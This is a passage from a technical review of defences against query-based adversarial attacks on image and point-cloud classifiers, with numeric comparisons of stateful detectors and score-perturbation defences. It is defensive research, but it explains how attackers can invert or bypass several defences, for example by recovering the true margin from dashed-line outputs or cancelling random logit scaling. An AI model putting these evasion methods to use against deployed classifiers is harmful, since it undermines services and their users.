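This limit is too loose to matter in practice. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) reports that pairs of pictures in its CIFAR-10 tests were about 20 apart on average in L2 distance. Noise of size β on each of a picture's 3,072 values has an L2 length of about 55β, so the limit drops well below 100% only once β exceeds roughly 0.36, or 92 of the 256 brightness levels. NES uses noise of about 0.001, and at that size the theorem does not rule out a detector that catches every attack and never flags an honest user's picture.

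Hooda and colleagues tested two detectors, Blacklight and PIHA. They measured false positives on up to 1 million pictures from each of two collections, and detection on noisy copies of 100 pictures. At every noise level, detecting more of the copies meant more false positives, and the trade-off got worse as the noise increased. Both detectors performed poorly on ImageNet once the noise level, β, exceeded 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels.

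Larger noise also makes the attack less effective. When the researchers followed gradients estimated with larger β, the classifier's loss rose less. (Their theorem on this point cannot be right as printed, because for very small β it implies that a quantity that shrinks to zero stays close to the length of the true gradient.) A query that escapes detection therefore may not help the attacker, so a service should measure how often attacks succeed as well as how often it detects them.

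### A rate of 0.1% at a million queries a day

Suppose a service receives 1 million honest queries a day, and attackers send another 1,000, all of which the detector flags:

| False positive rate | Honest queries flagged per day | Honest share of all flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 91% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, half of the flagged queries are honest, even though the detector catches every attack query. On a day without attacks, all flagged queries are honest. At one minute each, reviewing the flagged honest queries would take an employee almost 17 hours a day.

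If 10,000 customers each send 100 queries a day and the flags fall at random, about 9.5% of customers have at least one query flagged per day. A service that closed accounts at the first flag would close 95% of these accounts within 30 days.

These figures treat 0.1% as the false-match rate per query. Hooda and colleagues' formula gives the rate for one pair of pictures, but a service compares each query with every picture it has stored. If every comparison had an independent 0.1% chance of a false match, a service with only 1,000 stored pictures would flag 63% of honest queries. With 1 million stored pictures, the rate per comparison would have to be about one in a billion to keep the rate per query at 0.1%.

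### Honest pictures that look alike

False positives do not fall at random. A fixed camera sends one picture after another of the same scene, and a detector that looks only at similarity can mistake them for an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, by Lee, Fang and Chang, tests this with sequences of 50 pictures, 100 sequences of each type. The table shows how many of each 100 the detectors flagged:

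| Type of sequence | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | Retuned Blacklight, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | New detector, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries from five attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Random pictures | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy copies of one picture | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With its standard settings, Blacklight flagged nearly every camera sequence. The researchers then chose settings that maximised its overall accuracy, which removed all the false positives but also about half of the true detections.

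These results look much worse than the 1.74% of video frames that Blacklight flagged in its original tests, partly because they count 50-frame sequences rather than single frames. At 1.74% per frame, about 58% of 50-frame sequences would contain at least one flagged frame if the flags were independent. Frames from a fixed camera are also likely to be more alike than frames from assorted videos of faces.

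Different objects can look alike too. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, measured false positives for AdvQDet, a detector from 2024. AdvQDet compares pictures using a retrained version of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with text. They counted how often a traffic sign triggered an alarm by resembling a sign from a different class:

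| Sign | Flagged at a similarity threshold of 0.90 | Flagged at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 | 100% | 33.3% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |

These errors are especially harmful because AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored prediction for the most similar earlier picture instead of refusing it, so a customer who sends a 30 sign could get the answer for an 80 sign. At the 0.90 threshold, Ali and colleagues also found that 97.5% of pictures of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, matched pictures of non-cancerous lesions. Among ImageNet classes, with 50 pictures each, the rate ranged from 6% for lemons to 58% for great white sharks. Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining AdvQDet on such collections might reduce the problem.

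A service whose customers send photos of road signs, medical images or camera stills needs to test a similarity detector on their queries, in the order they send them.

### Adding the sequence of scores

The new detector in the camera test has two phases. Phase 1 groups similar queries, using a version of Blacklight's matching with wider bins and more randomness. Once a group reaches 15 queries, phase 2 checks whether the classifier's scores follow a pattern over time. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. Lee and colleagues expect no drift when honest users submit pictures, even similar ones.

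Phase 2 takes the class that the classifier predicted for the first picture and lists that class's score for every picture in the group. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether values in a series are related to earlier ones. For neighbouring scores, the calculation is:

r = Σ(pₜ − p̄)(pₜ₊₁ − p̄) / Σ(pₜ − p̄)²

Q = n(n + 2)·r²/(n − 1)

Here pₜ is the score of picture t, p̄ is the average score and n is the number of pictures. The full test adds similar terms for scores further apart. A large Q gives a small p-value, the probability of a pattern at least this strong if the scores were unrelated. The detector flags the group if the p-value is below 0.025.

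The order of the scores makes the difference. In this invented example, both sequences contain the same six scores:

| Sequence | Scores for "cat" | r | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.70, 0.68, 0.65, 0.61, 0.58, 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Camera | 0.68, 0.70, 0.61, 0.56, 0.65, 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

Six scores are too few to flag even a steady fall. With 15 equally spaced falling scores, r would be 0.80 and the p-value about 0.0006.

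A second test lets the service use a looser first one. If phase 1 flagged 5% of honest groups and phase 2 flagged 2% of those, the two together would flag 0.1% of honest groups. However, an attack escapes if either phase misses it. The scores of honest pictures can also drift, for instance when a camera films a street at dusk. The camera test found no false positives among 100 sequences, but it doesn't cover every kind of scene.

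In a larger test, the researchers hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 dataset pictures and 2,000 camera stills. The new detector caught an average of 100% of attack queries on both datasets, compared with 97% for Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. The reported false positive rates were 0% and 6% for the new detector, and 31% and 42% for Blacklight. These figures are hard to interpret:

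- The paper defines the rate here as the share of flagged queries that are honest, which is not the usual false positive rate. If all 20 attacks on ImageNet pictures were in one stream, 6% would mean about 64 honest queries out of 7,000, or 0.9%.
- The researchers shuffled the camera stills, which removes any drift over time and makes phase 2's task easier.

On average, detection took about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, so many DPAttack runs on ImageNet pictures could finish first.

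Lee and colleagues tested only phase 1 of the detector against an attacker who knows the defence. They ran two attacks, modified with the adaptive method of Feng and colleagues, on 20 pictures from each dataset, and no attempt succeeded within 50,000 queries. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to avoid the score test, so their claim that the whole detector is robust goes beyond the evidence.

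### Cropping each query at random

Ali and colleagues tested whether random resized cropping would strengthen AdvQDet. The service cuts a random part out of each query and enlarges it to the original size, so the attacker no longer controls exactly what it processes. They used an attack that they had designed to defeat detectors of this kind, on 200 ImageNet pictures. Each new run represents an attacker who waits until the service clears its store and then starts again:

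| Runs completed | L-infinity budget in the latest run | Success without cropping | Success with cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The success rates are cumulative. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* gives the improvement in its abstract as "up to 26.5%", which is the percentage-point difference between 75.5% and 49.0%. Relative to the original rate, cropping prevented about 35% of the successes, partly by raising the average share of queries detected from 53% to 68% in the last row.

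Ali and colleagues also adapted the attack to the cropping and raised its limit from 700 to 5,000 queries. In a single run with a budget of 0.05, its success rate rose from 11% to 17%. This was a small test against an attacker who knows the defence, and more runs or further adjustments might have raised the rate again. They give no figures for how cropping affects accuracy or false positives on honest users' pictures, and a service would need both before adopting it.

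### Training the detector's responses

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues have the service respond to a match by returning the class with the second-highest probability instead of refusing the query. This wrong label looks like any other answer, so it doesn't reveal that the service has noticed the attack, as a refusal would.

Like the 2019 detector, this one compares codes from a neural network, but it measures only the new query's distance from the last query it flagged. If that distance is below a radius between 0 and 1, it flags the new query and returns the wrong label. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's actual label.

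The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train a second network to choose the radius for each query. The network was rewarded for intercepting attacks. For honest queries, it lost a point if the service gave a wrong answer, and otherwise received a larger reward for a smaller radius. The attackers could use the same kind of training to choose their own settings based on the labels they received.

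The table shows targeted attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with 100 attempts per test, up to 5,000 queries and an L2 budget of 3. BAGS is a variant of the Boundary Attack that chooses its random steps more selectively.

| Detector | Attacker | HopSkipJump success | BAGS success |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | standard | 100% | 5% |
| none | trained | 100% | 100% |
| fixed radius | standard | 7% | 0% |
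| fixed radius | trained against this detector | 85% | 93% |
| trained, then frozen | trained against this detector | 2% | 30% |
| still learning | still learning, best result for the attacker | 23% | 5% |
| still learning | still learning, best result for the defender | 1% | 0% |

Accuracy on honest queries was 91.69% without a detector and at least 91.37% with one. At 1 million queries a day, the largest drop, 0.32 percentage points, would mean about 3,200 more wrong answers a day. The number of altered answers could be higher, because the second-choice label is sometimes correct when the first is wrong.

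Half of the queries in these tests came from attacks, far more than most services would expect. Accuracy fell slightly when the researchers removed the attacks without retraining the detector. Their legitimate queries were noisy dataset pictures, so the tests do not show how often the detector would mislead the owner of a fixed camera. The owner might never notice, because the service gives no sign that it has flagged a picture.

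The detector's protection also depends on the attacks it was trained on. When the researchers combined HopSkipJump with the adaptive method of Feng and colleagues, the attack succeeded in 50% of attempts, the same rate as against Blacklight. After they retrained the detector on this attack, 5% of attempts still succeeded, so the paper's claim that the detector can "fully withstand" the attack is too strong.

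### Why both sides should adapt in tests

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use these experiments to argue for a different way of testing defences:

1. If a classifier always answers truthfully, an attack such as HopSkipJump can keep improving its picture. The service must therefore sometimes give another answer.
2. That answer has to depend on earlier queries, because an honest customer could send exactly the same picture as an attacker.
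3. Once the service fixes its rule, the attacker can learn the best response to it from the answers.
4. The defender should therefore retrain against the strongest attacker found so far, and the attacker against the new detector. Neither a detector nor an attack can be judged by tests in which the other side stands still.

The first step does not hold in general. HopSkipJump's convergence proof does not guarantee an adversarial image within the perturbation budget, and a classifier that returns its actual predictions is safe if its decision boundary lies beyond that budget. On handwritten digits, standard HopSkipJump succeeded in only 30% of attempts against an adversarially trained network with no detector.

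There is stronger evidence for the later steps. Against the same fixed detector, training raised HopSkipJump's success rate from 7% to 85%. A service that had tested only the standard attack would have badly overestimated its protection.

This kind of testing still has no natural end point. When the attacker and defender trained at the same time, HopSkipJump's success rate was 23% or 1%, depending on the training settings. The researchers note that the usual convergence guarantees don't apply. Their training can only adjust the controls they gave each side, so it doesn't cover attacks that work in a new way. They tested two attacks, one at a time, on two datasets of small images.

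Ali and colleagues show that an incomplete evaluation can miss weaknesses that an existing attack exposes. GWAD, a 2025 detector that looks for patterns in the differences between consecutive queries, was one of three detectors whose designers had reported a 0% success rate for Feng and colleagues' adaptive method. GWAD's designers had measured perturbations only in L2. When Ali and colleagues ran the ordinary Square Attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, it succeeded on 63.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and nearly all of the resulting images also met GWAD's original L2 limit.

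They recommend five checks for any new detector:

- Measure the false positive rate.
- Test L-infinity attacks as well as L2 attacks.
- Let the attacker start again after the service clears its store.
- Try several realistic perturbation budgets.
- Include an attack designed specifically to evade the detector.

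## Giving coarser or noisier answers

A service can also answer every query but give less information in each answer, so an attacker makes less progress with the same number of queries. It can shorten or round the scores, add noise to them, or report scores that lead the attacker in the wrong direction.

### Fewer, rounded or missing scores

Listing only the top few classes does little against an untargeted attack, which needs just the two highest scores. It hinders targeted attacks such as targeted NES more, because the target class is usually missing from the list at first.

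Rounding hides small changes. With two decimals, the displayed score changes only when the true score crosses a threshold such as 0.695 or 0.705. These thresholds are 0.01 apart, so a change of 0.001 crosses one about 10% of the time. If the true score for "cat" is 0.702, an attacker who moves it by 0.001 sees 0.70 whichever pixels they change, and measures a slope of zero. Scores below 0.005 appear as 0.00. In ZOO's bagel picture, the piano's probability of 0.0006% would have to grow more than 800-fold before the display changed to 0.01.

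The attacker can respond by making larger changes to the image, as Square Attack does, or by looking for a threshold where the rounded score changes. If an image has a displayed score of 0.70 and a blend of it with another image has 0.69, a binary search between them finds the point where the true score is 0.695. A small change there has about an even chance of altering the displayed score, so the attacker can treat the threshold as a decision boundary and estimate its direction as HopSkipJump does.

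The coarsest useful answer is the label alone. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, compared Square Attack with RamboAttack, which uses only labels, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The network classified 94.78% of the pictures correctly before the attacks. After 2,500 queries per picture, its accuracy was:

| L2 budget | Square Attack (scores) | RamboAttack (labels) |
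|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.75% | 94.78% |
| 1.0 | 2.22% | 94.74% |
| 1.5 | 0.31% | 94.10% |
| 2.0 | 0.02% | 69.50% |
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 10.38% |

Withholding the scores gave almost complete protection at small budgets but very little at a budget of 2.5. The attack still works because labels reveal the decision boundary, and a service that sells labels has to return them. Customers also lose the confidence scores, which they may need to decide which pictures a person should check.

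### How many repetitions cancel the noise

Suppose the service adds an independent random error with standard deviation s to each score. The attacker's finite difference along a direction u becomes:

[F(x + hu) + n₁ − F(x − hu) − n₂] / 2h = Δ/2h + (n₁ − n₂)/2h

Here Δ is the true change in the score between the two pictures, and n₁ and n₂ are the errors. Their difference has a standard deviation of s√2, which averaging over N pairs reduces to s√(2/N). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore:

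Δ / (s√(2/N)) = (Δ/s)·√(N/2)

It reaches 1 when N = 2(s/Δ)². For a score change of 0.001 and noise of 0.01, that takes 2 × 10² = 200 pairs, or 400 queries for one direction. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the attacker's chance of getting the sign of the slope right grows like this:

| Pairs | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 59% |
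| 50 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 200 | 1 | 84% |
| 800 | 2 | 98% |

An attacker who estimates a whole gradient doesn't have to repeat any query, because averaging over many directions also averages out the noise. If the typical score change is 0.001, matching the accuracy of a noise-free estimate takes about 201 times as many query pairs when every pair uses a new direction, and about 400 times as many when each direction is repeated 200 times. Repetition is more useful in SimBA and Square Attack, where the attacker must decide whether to keep one particular change.

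Larger changes save far more queries. If the attacker makes h ten times larger and the score keeps changing at the same rate, Δ rises to 0.01 and two pairs are enough for a ratio of 1. However, the slope measured over a long step may differ from the slope at the picture itself.

A service can easily recognise exact repeats of a query, so it could store its first answer and return it each time. Averaging would then be useless until the attacker altered each copy slightly, and a similarity detector could flag those altered copies.

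### Noise in the picture or in the scores

The service can add noise to the picture before classifying it, or to the scores afterwards. Either can change the predicted label, but with noisy scores the service can prevent this by moving the original top class back to first place.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reports that even small noise in the picture neutralises most query attacks. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) argues that such results overestimate the protection small noise gives, because the attacker can make larger changes. When the noise and NES's changes both had a size of 0.01 per value, NES almost always succeeded on CIFAR-10.

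In Random Noise Defense, the service answers a query x with the scores for x + νv, where v is fresh normal noise and ν sets its size. The attacker compares f(x + μu + νv₁) with f(x + νv₂), where μ is the size of their own change. The classifier's slopes magnify the noise and the attacker's change equally, so the outcome depends mainly on the ratio α = ν/μ. Qin and colleagues prove that gradient-estimating attacks need a number of queries at most proportional to:

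(α + √2/2)²

With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, α is 20 and this limit is about 860 times as high as without noise. If the attacker raises μ to 0.02, the limit is only about 6 times as high.

*Dashed Line Defense* criticises this theory for giving only upper bounds. Even if an attacker provably needs at most a certain number of queries, far fewer might be enough. Qin and colleagues' theorem on random search has the same problem, because it gives a maximum for how often the noise can mislead the attacker, while a defender would want a guaranteed minimum.

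The experiments are therefore more informative. Qin and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and chose the best step size and number of repeats for each attack:

| Classifier | Accuracy | NES fails | Bandits fail | Square Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.90% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Ordinary, noise 0.02 | 73.00% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuned on noisy pictures, noise 0.05 | 71.15% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
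| Adversarially trained | 61.60% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarially trained, noise 0.05 | 58.15% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

Noise of 0.02 lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, which at a million queries a day would mean about 19,000 more wrong answers daily. Square Attack still succeeded on almost 90% of the pictures.

When Square Attack repeated each measurement ten times within a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, its failure rate on ImageNet against Qin and colleagues' defence fell from 35.3% to 17.1%. With the same averaging, the failure rate of NES rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%. Qin and colleagues' conclusion that averaging has a limited effect on their defence therefore holds for NES but not for Square Attack.

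### Multiplying the scores by a random number

*Random Logit Scaling* leaves the label alone. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. The service multiplies all the logits by one random number m, drawn for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. The ratio between any two probabilities then becomes:

p′ᵢ/p′ⱼ = (pᵢ/pⱼ)ᵐ

The ranking stays the same because m is positive. For three classes with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, m = 0.5 gives 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, while m = 2 gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

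The researchers tested averaging with Square Attack on CIFAR-10, allowing 1,000 steps per picture. Repeating each query ten times raised the attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% against random scaling, and from 56.8% to 82.7% against noise of 0.01 added to the picture. They acknowledge that enough repeats would remove the randomness, but note that the attack would then need more queries and be easier to detect.

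The formula suggests that an attacker could get round the defence with fewer queries. The logarithm of p′ᵢ/p′ⱼ is m times the logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ, so dividing one such logarithm by another cancels m. In the example, ln(0.70/0.20) ÷ ln(0.70/0.10) is 0.64, and the scaled scores give the same result for any m. This ratio falls to zero as the second class's score approaches the first's, so an attacker could minimise it instead of the margin. Rounding the scores would make this harder, especially when m is large. The paper's adaptive tests rely on averaging and don't cover this approach.

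### Scores that point the wrong way

Chen and colleagues call their defence AAA, after the paper's title. It changes the reported scores so that a better adversarial picture usually looks worse. The service measures the margin between the top two logits, ℓ, and divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6. In the linear version, it reflects each margin about the centre c of its interval:

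reported margin = c − (ℓ − c)

| True margin | Interval | Centre | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 to 12 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 0 to 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 to 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 to 6 | 3 | 5 |

An attacker who lowers the margin from 7 to 5 sees a large improvement. From there, every small step towards the decision boundary raises the reported margin, so the attacker rejects that step.

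The service then searches for a set of logits that has the reported margin and gives the top class a realistic probability. The search takes 100 small optimisation steps, which added about 0.15 milliseconds per picture in the researchers' test. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network with AAA still classified 80.59% of the pictures correctly. Accuracy was 67.44% for an adversarially trained network, 49.15% with noise added to the picture and 0.09% with no defence.

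An attacker who knows about the reflection can accept steps that raise the reported margin. Chen and colleagues tried this attack, and accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.36% to 57.31%, so they designed a second version in which the reported margin follows a sine wave, rising in some parts of each interval and falling in others. Accuracy then stayed above 76% whether the attacker followed the scores, went against them or tried both directions.

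Those tests stopped at 100 queries, too few to expose the weakness of the sine version. *Random Logit Scaling* and *Dashed Line Defense* both describe an attacker who follows the scores until progress stops, goes against them until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. In the *Random Logit Scaling* tests, this method raised Square Attack's success rate against the sine version from 45.8% to 81.4%. The successful attacks averaged 2,946 queries.

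### Newer defences and adaptive attackers

The defence in *Dashed Line Defense* breaks the reported margin into short pieces that alternate between two lines. For a true margin ℓ between 0 and 6, the service reports either 1.8 + 0.7ℓ or 1.8 − 0.3ℓ, and switches between them every 0.12. It reports a true margin of 3.00 as 3.90 and one of 3.06 as 0.882. One line rises with the true margin and the other falls, so changes in the reported margin don't reliably show whether the true margin is rising or falling.

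The researchers ran Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with 2,500 queries each. The table shows the share that a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly:

| Attacker's rule | No defence | Noise in the picture, 0.02 | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the scores | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Alternate directions when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
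| Accept some worse steps, less often over time | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The dashed line held up best, but the rule that damaged it most is a weak attack in general, since it left even the undefended network with 58.1%. An attacker who knows the settings could do much better. When the true margin is between 0 and 6, a reported margin above 1.8 must come from the rising line and one below 1.8 from the falling line. The attacker can therefore recover the true margin, which is (3.90 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.00 for a reported 3.90 and (1.8 − 0.882)/0.3 = 3.06 for a reported 0.882. The same method works on the other intervals, so the protection depends on keeping the settings secret. The linear version of AAA has the same weakness.

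The most recent comparison is in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026. The defence it proposes uses the classifier's own gradients to choose scores that imply a different gradient from the true one, without changing the label. The table gives untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10 within 1,000 queries, with budgets of 0.05 for L-infinity and 1 for L2:

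| Defence | Loss of accuracy | Bandits, L-infinity | Square Attack, L2 | Square Attack, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.0% | 87.8% | 99.4% |
| Noise in the picture, 0.01 | 1% | 41.5% | 24.9% | 80.5% |
| Noise in the logits, 1.0 | 0.6% | 47.7% | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| Random scaling | 0% | 25.1% | 12.8% | 47.3% |
| AAA, sine | 0.1% | 38.1% | 9.8% | 43.4% |
| Gradient confusion | 0% | 28.1% | 4.2% | 30.7% |

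The researchers' explanation for these results is incomplete. On ten CIFAR-10 images, they measured an implied gradient that averaged only 25 to 28 degrees from the true one, a cosine of about 0.9. NES succeeds with estimates whose cosine is about 0.01, so the error in direction alone can't explain so many failures. Sudden jumps in the reported scores may also contribute.

They also tested averaging and alternating directions on an ImageNet vision transformer. The better of the two succeeded on 30.1% of the images against gradient confusion, 36.2% against random scaling and 40.5% against AAA. But the ordinary L-infinity Square Attack reached 33.8% against gradient confusion on the same network, so 30.1% understates what an attacker can achieve.

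Deterministic and random defences each have a real weakness. The paper argues for deterministic ones because, unlike random ones, they can't be weakened by averaging. *Random Logit Scaling*, which shares an author with it and appeared three months earlier, argues for random ones because attackers can learn to exploit a fixed rule.

### What honest customers lose

When a well-calibrated classifier reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, AAA reduced this error from 3.52% to 2.46%, while adding noise to the picture raised it to 6.32%. In a separate test on another network, random scaling raised it from 2.68% to 4.01%.

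These averages hide large errors on uncertain pictures. If a picture's true scores are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, random scaling with m between 0.5 and 10 raises the top score above 0.998 about half the time. AAA, by contrast, falsifies the gap between the top two scores, which a customer might use to spot unfamiliar pictures. Calibration error doesn't measure this drawback, because it covers only the top score.

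Gradient confusion distorts the scores most. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability between classes, compared with about 17 for random scaling, 14 for AAA and 6 for noise added to the image.

### Attackers who ignore the scores

AAA, random scaling, the dashed line defense and gradient confusion all leave the top label unchanged, so the decision boundary does not move. An attacker who sees only labels therefore gets the same answers as from an undefended classifier.

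Noise in the picture does affect such an attacker. In the earlier HopSkipJump example, where the search line was 40 long, a probe typically moved the picture less than a millionth of a unit towards or away from the boundary. Noise of 0.02 per value moves it about 0.02 in either direction, so the labels would carry almost no information about the probe. The attacker would have to use much larger probes or many more of them.

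Label-only attacks can succeed without the thousands of queries that Chen and colleagues and *Random Logit Scaling* give as their reason for focusing on score-based attacks, at least when the attack is untargeted and under L-infinity. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the label-only DPAttack succeeded on 51.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures after 100 queries. With the same perturbation budget, the score-based Square Attack reached only 30.7% after 1,000 queries against gradient confusion. The tests may have used different networks, but the gap suggests that an attacker facing gradient confusion would do better to ignore the scores.

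## Why query attacks came late to point clouds

Researchers had working query attacks on image classifiers by 2017. The first claim of such an attack on point clouds came in March 2022, in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* by Huang, Dong and colleagues. Papers on 3D attacks mention difficulties that might explain the gap, including the size of the input, its lack of order and the cost of queries.

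### How a point cloud classifier works

A point cloud comes from a depth camera, a laser scanner, or a program that samples points on a computer model of an object. Because its points have no order, a classifier should give the same answer for all N! ways of listing N points.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, built a network with this property. In its basic form, it works in three steps:

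1. Run each point separately through the same small network, which turns its three coordinates into 1,024 numbers called features.
2. For each feature, keep only the largest value found at any point. This is called max pooling.
3. Pass the 1,024 maxima to an ordinary neural network, which returns a score for each class.

The order of a list does not affect its maximum. If three points have the feature pairs (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4), the maxima are 0.7 and 0.9 however the points are ordered. The third point supplies neither maximum, so removing it leaves both unchanged. Qi and colleagues use the term "critical points" for those that do supply a maximum. When they deleted half of the points in each cloud, accuracy fell by only 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points.

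Simpler designs were less accurate than max pooling, which classified 87.1% of the test objects correctly. A network that read the coordinates as one fixed list reached 24.2%, and sorting the points first raised this to 45.0%.

The usual test collection is ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 classes, such as chairs, cars and vases. Researchers train on 9,843 of them and test on the other 2,468. They typically sample 1,024 points from the surface of each object.

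### Clouds are no larger than small pictures

A cloud of 1,024 points has 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 coordinates, and a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Estimating a gradient from random directions should therefore take about as many queries for one as for the other. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) says that adversarial examples are typically easier to create for images because there are fewer dimensions to change, but images don't have fewer dimensions in these standard benchmarks.

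The number of dimensions can't explain why query attacks came late to point clouds. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a cloud of 1,024 points, and query attacks on ImageNet classifiers were already working in 2017.

### Averaging two clouds

Many label-only attacks on images begin by blending the original picture with one from another class. This works because the pixel in row 10, column 20 of one picture has an obvious partner in the other. Points have no such partners. The toy example below lists the corners of one square in two orders and averages them line by line:

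| Line | First listing | Second listing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Both listings describe the same square, and PointNet would give them the same scores. Yet averaging them point by point gives a single point, whereas averaging a picture with itself would leave it unchanged.

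The order of the list also affects how researchers measure a perturbation. The L2 distance between the two listings is √8, or about 2.83, even though the shapes are identical. This causes no trouble if the attacker only moves points and leaves each one on its own line. To compare clouds in general, researchers often use the Chamfer distance, which Naderi and Bajić define as follows for clouds P and Q:

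C(P, Q) = Σ_q min_p ‖p − q‖² + Σ_p min_q ‖p − q‖²

The formula compares each point with the nearest point in the other cloud, so the distance between two listings of the same points in different orders is zero. It also works when the attacker adds or removes points.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, give the failure of averaging as the first reason why label-only image attacks do not carry over. This makes such an attack harder, but not impossible. If the attacker fixes the order of both lists of points, the label still changes somewhere on the line between them, and a binary search finds that place. But the cloud found there may look like neither object, which leaves the attacker with a large deformation to undo. Pairing each point with a nearby point in the other cloud before averaging would fix the toy example, but the points of a chair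 and an aeroplane have no natural pairing.

Score-based attacks avoid this problem because they start from the original cloud and never blend it with another. Huang and colleagues ran SimBA on point clouds as a baseline for their own attack, treating each of the 3,072 coordinates as a direction. It fooled the networks PAConv and CurveNet every time, taking 73 and 115 queries on average. On PointNet++, a successor to PointNet, it succeeded on 94.9% of the clouds, with an average of 684 queries. SimBA and PointNet++ were both available in 2019, so someone could have run the PointNet++ test three years earlier.

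### Smooth changes without a grid

The lack of a grid is a bigger problem for methods that save queries. Square Attack overwrites blocks of neighbouring pixels, the bandit attack stores one value per tile, and SimBA-DCT adds cosine waves across the image, all of which require rows and columns.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, present a transfer attack called AOF and note that the ordinary Fourier transform can't separate the smooth part of a cloud from its fine detail. They use a graph Fourier transform instead:

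1. Link each point to its nearest neighbours and give each link the weight w = exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the length of the link and s controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
2. Put the weights in a matrix A and the sum of each row on the diagonal of a matrix D. The difference L = D − A is the graph Laplacian.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of L and sort them by eigenvalue. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every point and acts like a wave over the surface.

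For an eigenvector v of length 1, the eigenvalue is the sum of w·(vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all links. It is small when linked points have similar values, so the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are the smoothest. The attacker can write the x, y and z coordinates as weighted sums of these eigenvectors, just as the cosine transform writes pixel values as weighted sums of cosine waves.

Most of an object's recognisable shape is in the smooth waves. PointNet classified 96.54% of the training objects correctly with the first 100 of the 1,024 eigenvectors, and 99.84% with the complete clouds. For DGCNN, a network that uses each point's neighbours, accuracy fell from 100% to 88.51%. Keeping 100 waves per coordinate would leave an attacker with 300 numbers to choose instead of 3,072, and computing the waves takes no queries. These accuracy figures don't prove that 300 numbers are enough for a query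 attack, but a substitute for the image methods existed before March 2022.

### Stray points

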